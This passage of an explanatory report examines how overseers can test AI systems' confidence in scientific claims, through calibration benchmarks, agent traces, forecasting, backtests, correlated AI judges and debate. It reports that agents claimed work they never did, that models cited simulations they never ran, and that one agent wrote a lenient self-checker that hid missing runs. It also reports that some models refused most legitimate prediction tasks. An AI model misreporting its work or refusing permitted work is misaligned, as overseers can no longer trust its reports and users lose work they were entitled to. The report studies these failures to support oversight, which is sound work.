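In each case, a published experiment had tested the hypothesis directly. The team hid that experiment's result from the model and provided up to 16 other results instead. Some were closely related, such as the same drug's effect in different cells, and others were irrelevant. The model then gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. The team chose the hypotheses so that half were true.

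In July 2026, they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They also trained Qwen3, a much smaller open model, and called the result Ibis0. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and how often claims given that probability were true.

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
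| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning, untrained | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

Both leading models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than those of a constant 50% forecast. On average, their probabilities were about 25 percentage points lower than the share of hypotheses that turned out to be true.

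The test may be partly at fault. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements are significant, and only about 10% of the pairs of genes and cell lines are dependencies. A model that expected most such hypotheses to fail, as they do in the laboratory, would be too pessimistic on a test where half of them succeed. The results by field fit this explanation. The genetics catalogue consists mostly of positive findings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 there, better than 0.25. But a mistaken prior is probably not the whole problem, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse.

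Training helped considerably. After each answer, the team gave the model a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², so it did best by stating its real probability. After training, reasoning before answering gave no further benefit. The classifier version, which outputs a single number instead of text, had the best Brier score and the best ranking. The comparison favours Ibis0, because it had trained on 96,000 examples from the same three fields and the leading models had not. More than half of the genetics test results had also appeared in the training evidence, but leaving out such overlaps changed the average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

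An overseer who already has a set of answered questions can improve calibration more easily by fitting a simple formula to those answers. The formula can rescale a model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies, but it doesn't change which claims the model ranks as more likely. Igoe and colleagues found that this brought calibration close to that of Ibis0.

### Overreaction, and the choice of experiments

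The models saw the evidence one result at a time, so the team could also check how much each result changed their probabilities. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones, but by too much. The team measured this with a slope β, which is 1 if a model changes its log-odds by the right amount. If β is 0.5, a result that led the model to quadruple its odds should only have doubled them.

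Every model had a β below 1. Untrained Qwen3, answering at once, had 0.13, the version of Ibis0 that answers at once had 0.89, and the two leading models fell in between. These figures overstate the overreaction of models that write their answers as text, because their numbers may vary slightly each time, and this random variation looks like a reaction to evidence. The classifier version always gives the same number for the same input, but its β was still only 0.41. It also had the best Brier score, so good forecasts overall do not guarantee that a model responds sensibly to each new result. When an AI becomes much more confident after a single experiment, an overseer should discount the jump.

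In another test, the model chose which of 16 hidden results to reveal next. When asked to choose directly, the best leading model gained 0.062 bits of information from its first choice, roughly enough to move from 50% to 65%. A random choice gained 0.023 bits. A program that used Ibis0 to calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be gained 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best leading model. That is enough to move from 50% to 73%. Ibis0 did no better than the others when asked to choose directly, so the improvement required both the explicit calculation and the calibrated model.

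The factor of 2.5 probably exaggerates the practical benefit, because the team used the classifier version of Ibis0 to measure the information gained, and the program used the same model to choose experiments. When the team instead measured how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose, the program needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

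### Calibration carried over to a new field, but ranking did not

Overseers will often work with an AI in a field where nobody has tested it. To simulate this, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier version on two of the fields and tested it on the third. They compared its improvement over untrained Qwen3 with the improvement from training on all three fields.

The model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. It kept almost none of the improvement in resolution, which measures discrimination (−7% to 10%). With genetics left out of training, its Brier score on genetics was 0.299, worse than the 0.154 it scored when genetics was included. The model had learned how high its probabilities should be in general, but not how to distinguish true genetic claims from false ones.

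Even the improvement in calibration may not hold elsewhere. Half of the hypotheses were true in every field, as the team points out, so a model could have improved its calibration just by learning to stay near 50%. In a field where only 5% of claims are true, always saying 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, while always saying 5% would give 0.0475 (lower is better). A better test would use fields with different shares of true claims.

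An overseer also can't correct for bias by raising every AI probability, because AI estimates are too low on some questions and too high on others. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The team removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, and its AUROC was 0.714.

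A model closely related to the one that was too cautious about biology was far too confident about its own proofs. The team's selection of problems made this worse, since a list of problems with high estimates will include many overestimates. The model was also predicting its own success, not whether each conjecture was true. Its ranking was still useful, as it settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

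### When the AI is given the likelihoods

In EDB-Bio, a model must decide what each result means and then combine the results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the second step separately. In its ProteinWorld task, an invented protein belongs to one of eight classes. The model receives the prior for each class, the probabilities needed to calculate every likelihood, and the results of up to six experiments. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to compare with the model's.

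Without time to reason, the models by the end gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian calculation that chose experiments using exact beliefs. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact answer, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched it throughout.

A harder version of the task had no exact formula and required a simulation. Models that could not run code recognized this, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again did about as well as the Bayesian. An overseer who receives a posterior from a complicated statistical model should therefore ask for the code and its output.

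The team also looked for probabilities that contradict one another, such as 60% for one outcome and 50% for another when the two cannot both happen. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most combinations of model and probability rule produced contradictions in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini's contradiction rate fell to 10% and Gemma had a single contradiction in 30 cases. Asking in separate conversations therefore shows how much a model's probabilities depend on the particular conversation.

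Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not among the newest models, so the arithmetic of Bayes' rule should no longer be the main worry. EDB-Bio shows that deciding what a result means is harder. This is another reason for an AI to report its likelihoods, so that experts can concentrate on whether they are reasonable.

### What agents do with their own results

Those tests gave the models the evidence, but an AI agent doing research has to collect evidence and then use it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks were routine, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution.

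A model then labelled each step in the records, or traces, of these runs as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, updating a belief and so on. In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. The agent changed a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26% of the traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. The software around the model accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

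The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own. The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks, where an unused result may not matter much. But agents also ignored evidence in 60% of the traces from tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, where doing so is hard to excuse. The 26% is hard to interpret without knowing how often there was anything to refute, since an agent whose first guess is right has no reason to revise it.

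*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on research that nobody had done before. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 computational follow-ups to published or recent papers and specified what a good follow-up would have to contain. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 described work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

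The standard was strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the scientists' other requirements. Many failures involved paperwork, and 128 papers lacked a required file or record. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, and the false claims of completed work are serious whatever the cause. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have been lenient with its own papers.

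Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that program. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent did not notice the four missing experiments. The team read 64 of the runs by hand and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58. An overseer should compare an agent's report with the plan it registered at the start, using a checker that the agent did not write.

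### Newer models and general forecasting

Researchers are also asking the newest models to predict laboratory results. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a growing collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine whose outcomes stay hidden until the model has made its prediction. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The two Claude models refused most of the tasks on safety grounds, so only 28 tasks were answered in all thirteen set-ups tested, compared with 94 in the eleven set-ups without those models. Refusals make average scores hard to compare, because the refused tasks may be easier or harder than the rest.

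AI has come further in forecasting world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots were behind by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 for the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. However, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

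Other comparisons give similar results. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer's Metaculus Cup still under way, a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten positions. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts in that benchmark date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

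Three differences help explain why AI can match professional forecasters but still score worse on biology than a constant guess of 50%. The best forecasting systems search for recent news and combine several models, while EDB-Bio tested single models that had only the evidence in the prompt. EDB-Bio also changed the natural frequencies of outcomes, which forecasting questions keep. Finally, developers of forecasting systems get answers within weeks or months and can learn from them. Ibis0 improved for a similar reason, so AI calibration will probably improve quickly in any science that produces plenty of answers.

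### The missing option

Every probability in these studies concerned something that people could check, whereas quantum gravity produces no checkable answers. Even in *Into the Unknown*, where the research questions were open, the scientists had written down in advance what a good paper must contain, and the judge checked for that content, not for whether the conclusions were true. Ranking did not carry over even between three fields of biology, so a good score in these tests is a weak guide to how well a system judges claims that nobody can test.

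An AI could also get a perfect score on both tests while giving no probability to the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is a theory nobody has stated. A hypothesis in EDB-Bio is either supported or not, and every protein in ProteinWorld belongs to one of eight listed classes.

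## How can an AI's confidence be tested when no experiment will settle the matter?

The tests in the last section scored AI systems against answers that researchers already had. Nobody has such an answer for a theory of quantum gravity, so an overseer deciding how much to trust an AI's 75% confidence in one needs other evidence. This could include the AI's record on other questions, its judgment of old disputes, the consistency of its probabilities, its agreement with other AI systems, and debate.

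### Track records

A track record is evidence about a new claim only if the claim resembles those in the record, and every claim resembles several groups of earlier claims. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, a nineteenth-century book on probability, the logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are harmed by it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who live there benefit. Both statistics are correct in the example, but they support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should live there.

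Suppose an AI gives its theory of quantum gravity a probability of 80%, and an overseer looks up earlier claims that the AI also rated at 80%.

| Earlier claims given 80% | Number settled | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific claims | 2,000 | 80% |
| Claims in physics | 300 | 70% |
| New fundamental theories in physics | 10 | 30% |
| Theories of quantum gravity | 0 | – |

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here the ten fundamental theories are the most relevant class with any results, but 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The 2,000 claims give a precise rate, but for a different kind of claim. Most are on the list because somebody could settle them quickly, which usually means they were narrow. In EDB-Bio, skill at ranking claims did not carry over even from two fields of biology to a third.

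An AI may have no track record with the deepest theories. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. It lists examples by AI for the first two, such as weather prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but shows only a question mark for the third.

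Records also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened. Many of these findings described failures that newer models no longer show, so an old record will often be too pessimistic. But a fundamental theory may go untested for decades, and by then the result will count towards the record of a model that nobody uses.

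### Old disputes and models that don't know the ending

A backtest provides more deep questions by using ones that were once open and have since been settled. A team could train a model only on text from before 1930, ask how probable continental drift is, and compare the answer with what geologists later found. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder version in which a model is trained on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it rediscovers general relativity.

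Several teams have built such models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used text from before 1900 and gave his model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Science and Technology Daily's Chinese article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026), the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics.

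Discovering a theory is harder than judging one. In a backtest, an overseer could describe both sides of a dispute to the model and ask for a probability. Levine and colleagues instead measured how surprising later events were to their model and whether it could learn to write simple computer programs.

The main danger is leakage, in which knowledge from after the cutoff gets into the training text. A library may have misdated a book, or an editor may have added a modern introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into the model. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a stricter approach for recent science, which trains a separate model from scratch for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only documents dated up to that year. Each model's vocabulary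 also comes only from those documents. The models were trained to fill in missing words, so they would need further training before they could be used to judge a theory.

A small leak can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model would honestly give the winning theory a probability of 40%, for a Brier score of 0.6² = 0.36. Traces of later knowledge pull it halfway to certainty, to 70%, and the score becomes 0.3² = 0.09. Half of the full leak has removed three quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the right answer, the share of the Brier score that disappears is

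$$1-(1-w)^2=w(2-w)$$

Leakage raises scores most where a forecast made without knowing the outcome would have been badly wrong. This is the case for disputes like continental drift, where the outcome surprised the experts, and those are the disputes an overseer most wants in the test.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only questions settled after their cutoffs, so no answer could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions settled earlier. A model legitimately knows more about events near its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage. A tester needs further evidence, such as a sudden change in the scores exactly at the cutoff, or a second model that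 could not have seen the answers.

This makes some published results hard to interpret. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that all but one of the models it tested did worse on papers published after their cutoffs, and concludes that the models struggle with truly novel problems. That may be true, but leakage or outdated knowledge could produce the same pattern.

Telling a modern model to forget what happened after 1930 doesn't work either, because models can't reliably tell when they could first have known something, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains. The benchmark in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) uses an AI to check whether an answer names anything from after the cutoff. That would catch a model that mentions plate tectonics when answering as if it were 1930, but not one that raises its confidence from 40%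 to 70% because of later knowledge it doesn't mention.

Whoever picks the disputes also knows how they ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that later shuts down. News reports stop mentioning it, so questions based on later news will leave it out, although a forecaster at the time could have been asked many questions about it. Similarly, a list drawn up today of the great disputes of 1912 will favour ideas that turned out to matter. Choosing the disputes from surveys written in 1912 would reduce this bias.

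To avoid leakage, Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, saved 200 AI-generated and other computer-generated astronomy questions on 17 August 2026 and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no model can have read yet. This precaution matters because, in Mao's earlier backtests, questions that a language model wrote directly were the closest in wording to later papers at every cutoff, but those papers answered them no more often than questions made from random templates.

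Even a perfect backtest has two weaknesses. First, models trained only on old text are weak, because little of it exists. Levine and colleagues' model did worse than an otherwise identical one trained on modern text, even on questions that made sense in 1930. A weak model's judgment of continental drift reveals little about GPT-6 Astra's judgment of gravity. Second, there are few deep disputes to test on. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 70% to its favoured theory in each of 30 disputes, it would be right 21 times on average, but anything from 16 to 26 would be unremarkable.

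### Probabilities that have to fit together

Consistency checks, which found several models contradicting themselves in the last section, can be done without knowing the outcome. An AI might give probabilities of 60% and 50% to two theories that can't both be true. If it bet on these figures, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first theory is true, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. It would spend $1.10 and get back at most $1.

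The same kind of check works with experiments that nobody can carry out. Suppose an AI gives theory A a probability of 75%. An overseer asks about an imaginary collider, and the AI answers that there is a 60% chance of a result that would raise A to 95%, and a 40% chance of one that would lower it to 60%. Its expected probability after the experiment is

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.60=0.81$$

By Bayes' rule, the AI's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. If that average is 81%, the AI should either change its present probability to 81% or change one of its other answers. Another check is to present the same evidence in a different order. Bayes factors have the same product in any order, so independent results should lead to the same final probability. Igoe and colleagues found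 that the models in their biology tests gave different probabilities when the order of the evidence changed.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a better Brier score whatever the truth turns out to be. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust an AI's figures, but correcting it may improve the score only slightly. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, and the AI gives them 60% and 50%. Changing these to 55% and 45% reduces the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whichever theory is true. If the second theory is true, the sum is still 0.605, compared with 0.5 if the AI had given each theory 50%. A short program can make an AI's probabilities consistent without any knowledge of physics, so consistency is only a weak reason to trust them.

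### How many judges is a panel of AIs?

An overseer could ask twenty AI systems to judge a theory. If they make their mistakes independently, their agreement is strong evidence. That evidence weakens as the correlation ρ between their errors rises from 0, where one system's mistake gives no information about another's, to 1, where they always fail together.

The average of n independent judgments, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. With correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent judges would have, namely

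$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Twenty judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. A million would count as less than 1.7, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding, for example, whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

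Better models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much separate information as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel of eleven that mixed leading models with weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). The quality of a panel's information therefore matters as well as the amount.

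Agreement between AI judges can also misleadingly suggest that a question has a clear answer. Mao asked people and models whether later papers had answered a set of research questions. Two careful people reached a Cohen's κ of only 0.17 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement), while leading models reached 0.60 with one another. Testing an AI judge only against other AI judges would have made it look far more reliable than its agreement with people suggests.

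All these correlations come from questions with reference answers. Quantum gravity has no such answers, so nobody can measure ρ there. It may well be high, because the models were trained on the same papers, and it is probably higher still among copies of one model, like the AI referees of Chandrasekaran's paper. As with human experts, adding more judges can't remove the chance of a mistake they all share.

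### Scoring answers against other answers

Dražen Prelec, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method in 2004 for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the truth. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average share that people predicted}}$$

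and people earn more for accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric mean.) The method relies on the fact that someone who holds an opinion usually takes it as a sign that others hold it too, so people expect their own opinion to be more common than everyone else does. In a large group with the same prior, Prelec proved, each person's best strategy is to answer honestly if the others do.

A related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and people predict on average that 80% will. "No" then has 35% of the answers and a predicted share of 20%, so it scores ln(35/20) = 0.56, while "yes" scores ln(65/80) = −0.21. "No" is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg, and it scores higher because those who knew the answer also knew that many people would get it wrong.

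Scoring an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted fails when everyone shares the mistake. If twenty AI models have all learned from the same textbooks that the Earth is at most 400 million years old, all will say so and predict that the others will too. The answer scores ln(1) = 0, and there is no informed minority to find. If one model dissents and everyone expected one dissenter, its answer also scores 0. The method can also favour a false belief. If 10% of astronomers believe in the planet Vulcan but people predict on average that only 3% do, Vulcan scores ln(10/3) = 1.2. Copies of one model could also satisfy the scoring rule by all giving the same dishonest answer, since honesty is the best strategy only when the others are honest.

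### Debate between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. One debater divides its case into smaller claims and the other attacks the weakest one. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge does not need to understand the whole argument.

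Debate can fail as a test if nobody can find the weakest claim. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest opponent knows that there is probably a mistake but not where. Whichever step it attacks has a 99% chance of being right, so the attack will nearly always fail. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

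*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a solution in which one AI, the prover, divides its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability, without locating the flaw. In the example, the estimator can give every claim 99%, which leaves the conclusion at 37%. To do better, the prover has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

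The method can reject good arguments, though. If each of the 100 steps had a 99.99% chance of being right, the conclusion should get about 99%, but an estimator that put each step at 99%, about one percentage point too low, would give it 37%. The proposal therefore needs a stability condition, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Without this condition, a true argument may not win, although an honest estimator can still defeat a false one.

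Experiments with people are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, one for a true statement and one for a false one. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct human judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

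Carro and colleagues also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. AI debaters may well be better than the judge at checking the steps of a physics derivation, so debate could help an overseer find gaps like the ones Oppenheim alleges. But there is no reason to think they are better at telling which consistent theory of gravity is true. However they break that question down, at least one part will be a claim about nature that the judge can't check. A debate between two theories also leaves out all the others.

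### Why being convinced is weak evidence

A debate ends when a judge is convinced, so its value depends on whether true claims convince people more often than false ones. AI systems are very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

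AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the team limited it to the length and speed of human messages, that fell to about 12 and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

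If an AI can convince an overseer of a false theory as often as a true one, the overseer's being convinced is no evidence that the theory is true (the Bayes factor is 1). Carro and colleagues found something close to this when they replaced the debate with a single AI that argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. The share of correct human judgments went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

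In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, experts tried to persuade survey participants. Physicists reading a technical argument might be harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it did not vanish. An overseer can limit the length of an AI's argument and, on settled questions, sometimes have it argue for the theory known to be false. If the AI convinces the overseer about equally often whether the theory it defends is true or false, being convinced by it about an unsettled theory should not change the probability the overseer assigns to that theory.

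### Honesty, coherence and truth

| Method | What it tests | How a false theory can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Truth of other claims | Success on easy claims may not carry over |
| Backtest | Truth in old disputes | The model may have seen the outcome |
| Consistency checks | Coherence | False beliefs can fit together |
| Agreement among AIs | Whether other systems share the opinion | They may share the mistake |
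| Bayesian truth serum | Honesty | Everyone may be honestly wrong |
| Debate | Honesty, and the soundness of an argument | The judge may be unable to check the decisive claim |

Only track records and backtests compare an AI's answers with the truth, and they use questions other than the one at issue. Debate tests honesty less directly than the truth serum does. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the link between winning debates and being honest depends on further assumptions about how developers train and use the system.

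None of the six methods tests whether an unsettled theory is true. Two AI systems could have equally good records, answer honestly and consistently, and defend every step of their arguments, while one puts the probability that a theory of gravity is true at 75% and the other puts it at 25%.

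## Which experiment would tell the rival theories apart?

Two AI systems may disagree about how likely a theory is, with one giving it a 75% probability and the other 25%, but still agree about what the theory and its rivals predict. If so, they can agree on which measurement would bring their probabilities closer together. An overseer who can't judge the theory can ask for that measurement.

### Working with several hypotheses

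In the 1890s, the American geologist Chamberlin warned in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* that people love their own explanations as parents love a child. They notice the facts that fit and neglect the rest. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation at the same time, so that none becomes the favourite.

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned this into a procedure in which researchers list the alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with whatever remains. He thought molecular biology and particle physics advanced quickly because their researchers did this routinely. One of his examples is a test of whether certain particle reactions conserve mirror symmetry. Three physicists thought of the test over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and saw by 4 a.m. that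 the reactions do not conserve it.

Platt recommended asking anyone who presents a theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?", and asking anyone who presents an experiment which hypothesis it could disprove. An overseer can ask an AI both questions without understanding the theory.

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that the faster sciences used his method more often, and that some of his historical cases don't fit it. They also raise the problems of unconceived alternatives and auxiliary assumptions. Platt's own article shows how an auxiliary assumption can mislead. He wrote that one version of a particle theory must be rejected because it predicted particles with a third of the electron's charge, which experiments had not found. Physicists now accept that such particles, called quarks, exist. The searches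 relied on the false assumption that quarks could be found on their own.

Even Fudge, a sympathetic reader, says in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* that the method works only if the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations. Chamberlin also thought several explanations could be true together. He believed rivers, glaciers and a sagging crust had all helped form the Great Lakes basins. An AI's list of hypotheses should therefore include combinations, or an experiment may wrongly exclude a cause because it was only part of the answer.

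### How much would a result reveal?

Most experiments change the odds without excluding anything, so an overseer needs to know how much a result is likely to change them. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Dennis Lindley proposed the standard measure in 1956. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the result:

$$\text{EIG}(x)=H_{\text{now}}-\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,H_{\text{after }y}\qquad\text{where}\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

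Here y is a possible result and pᵢ is the probability of theory i. H is 1 bit when two theories are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain.

Suppose theories A and B each have a probability of 50%, and an overseer can choose between two experiments.

| Chance of a positive result | A after a positive result | A after a negative result | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if A is true, 0.1 if B is true | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
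| 0.9 if A is true, 0.8 if B is true | 53% | 33% | 0.014 bits |

The second experiment is likely to give a positive result whichever theory is true, so supporters of both A and B could claim that their theory had passed a test. It would need at least 37 independent repeats to provide as much information as one run of the first experiment.

The expected gain also depends on the starting probabilities. If an AI is already 99% sure of A, it will calculate an expected gain of only 0.025 bits from the first experiment, and may honestly report that the experiment is hardly worth running. An overseer should repeat the calculation with even odds, because otherwise an overconfident AI will argue against the tests it most needs. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that expected information gain can also be derived from the logarithmic scoring rule, which is a proper scoring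 rule. The expected gain is the amount by which experimenters expect the result to improve their own score under that rule.

Calculating the gain usually works better than asking a model to pick an experiment by judgment, as the EDB-Bio tests suggested.

### Theories with adjustable numbers

Real theories often contain parameters that scientists can adjust after seeing the data, which makes rivals harder to separate. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, or it may attach somewhere else on the enzyme. Adding a large amount of the molecule should separate the two explanations, because it would crowd out the drug only if the drug is a competitor.

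The standard equations for enzymes show how much the substrate concentration matters when testing whether an inhibitor is competitive or noncompetitive. If a dose of the inhibitor halves the reaction rate when substrate is scarce, the competitive and noncompetitive models might predict rates of 4.8% and 4.5% of the enzyme's top speed at a low substrate concentration, a difference few laboratories could detect. At a concentration 100 times higher, they predict 83% and 45%.

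The oldest rule for such cases, from 1965, is to fit both models to the existing data and then measure where their predictions differ most. George Box and William Hill objected in 1967 that a large difference is useless if the predictions are very uncertain. For two models with predictions f₁ and f₂ and the same total error σ, their criterion is proportional to

$$\pi_1\pi_2\,\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

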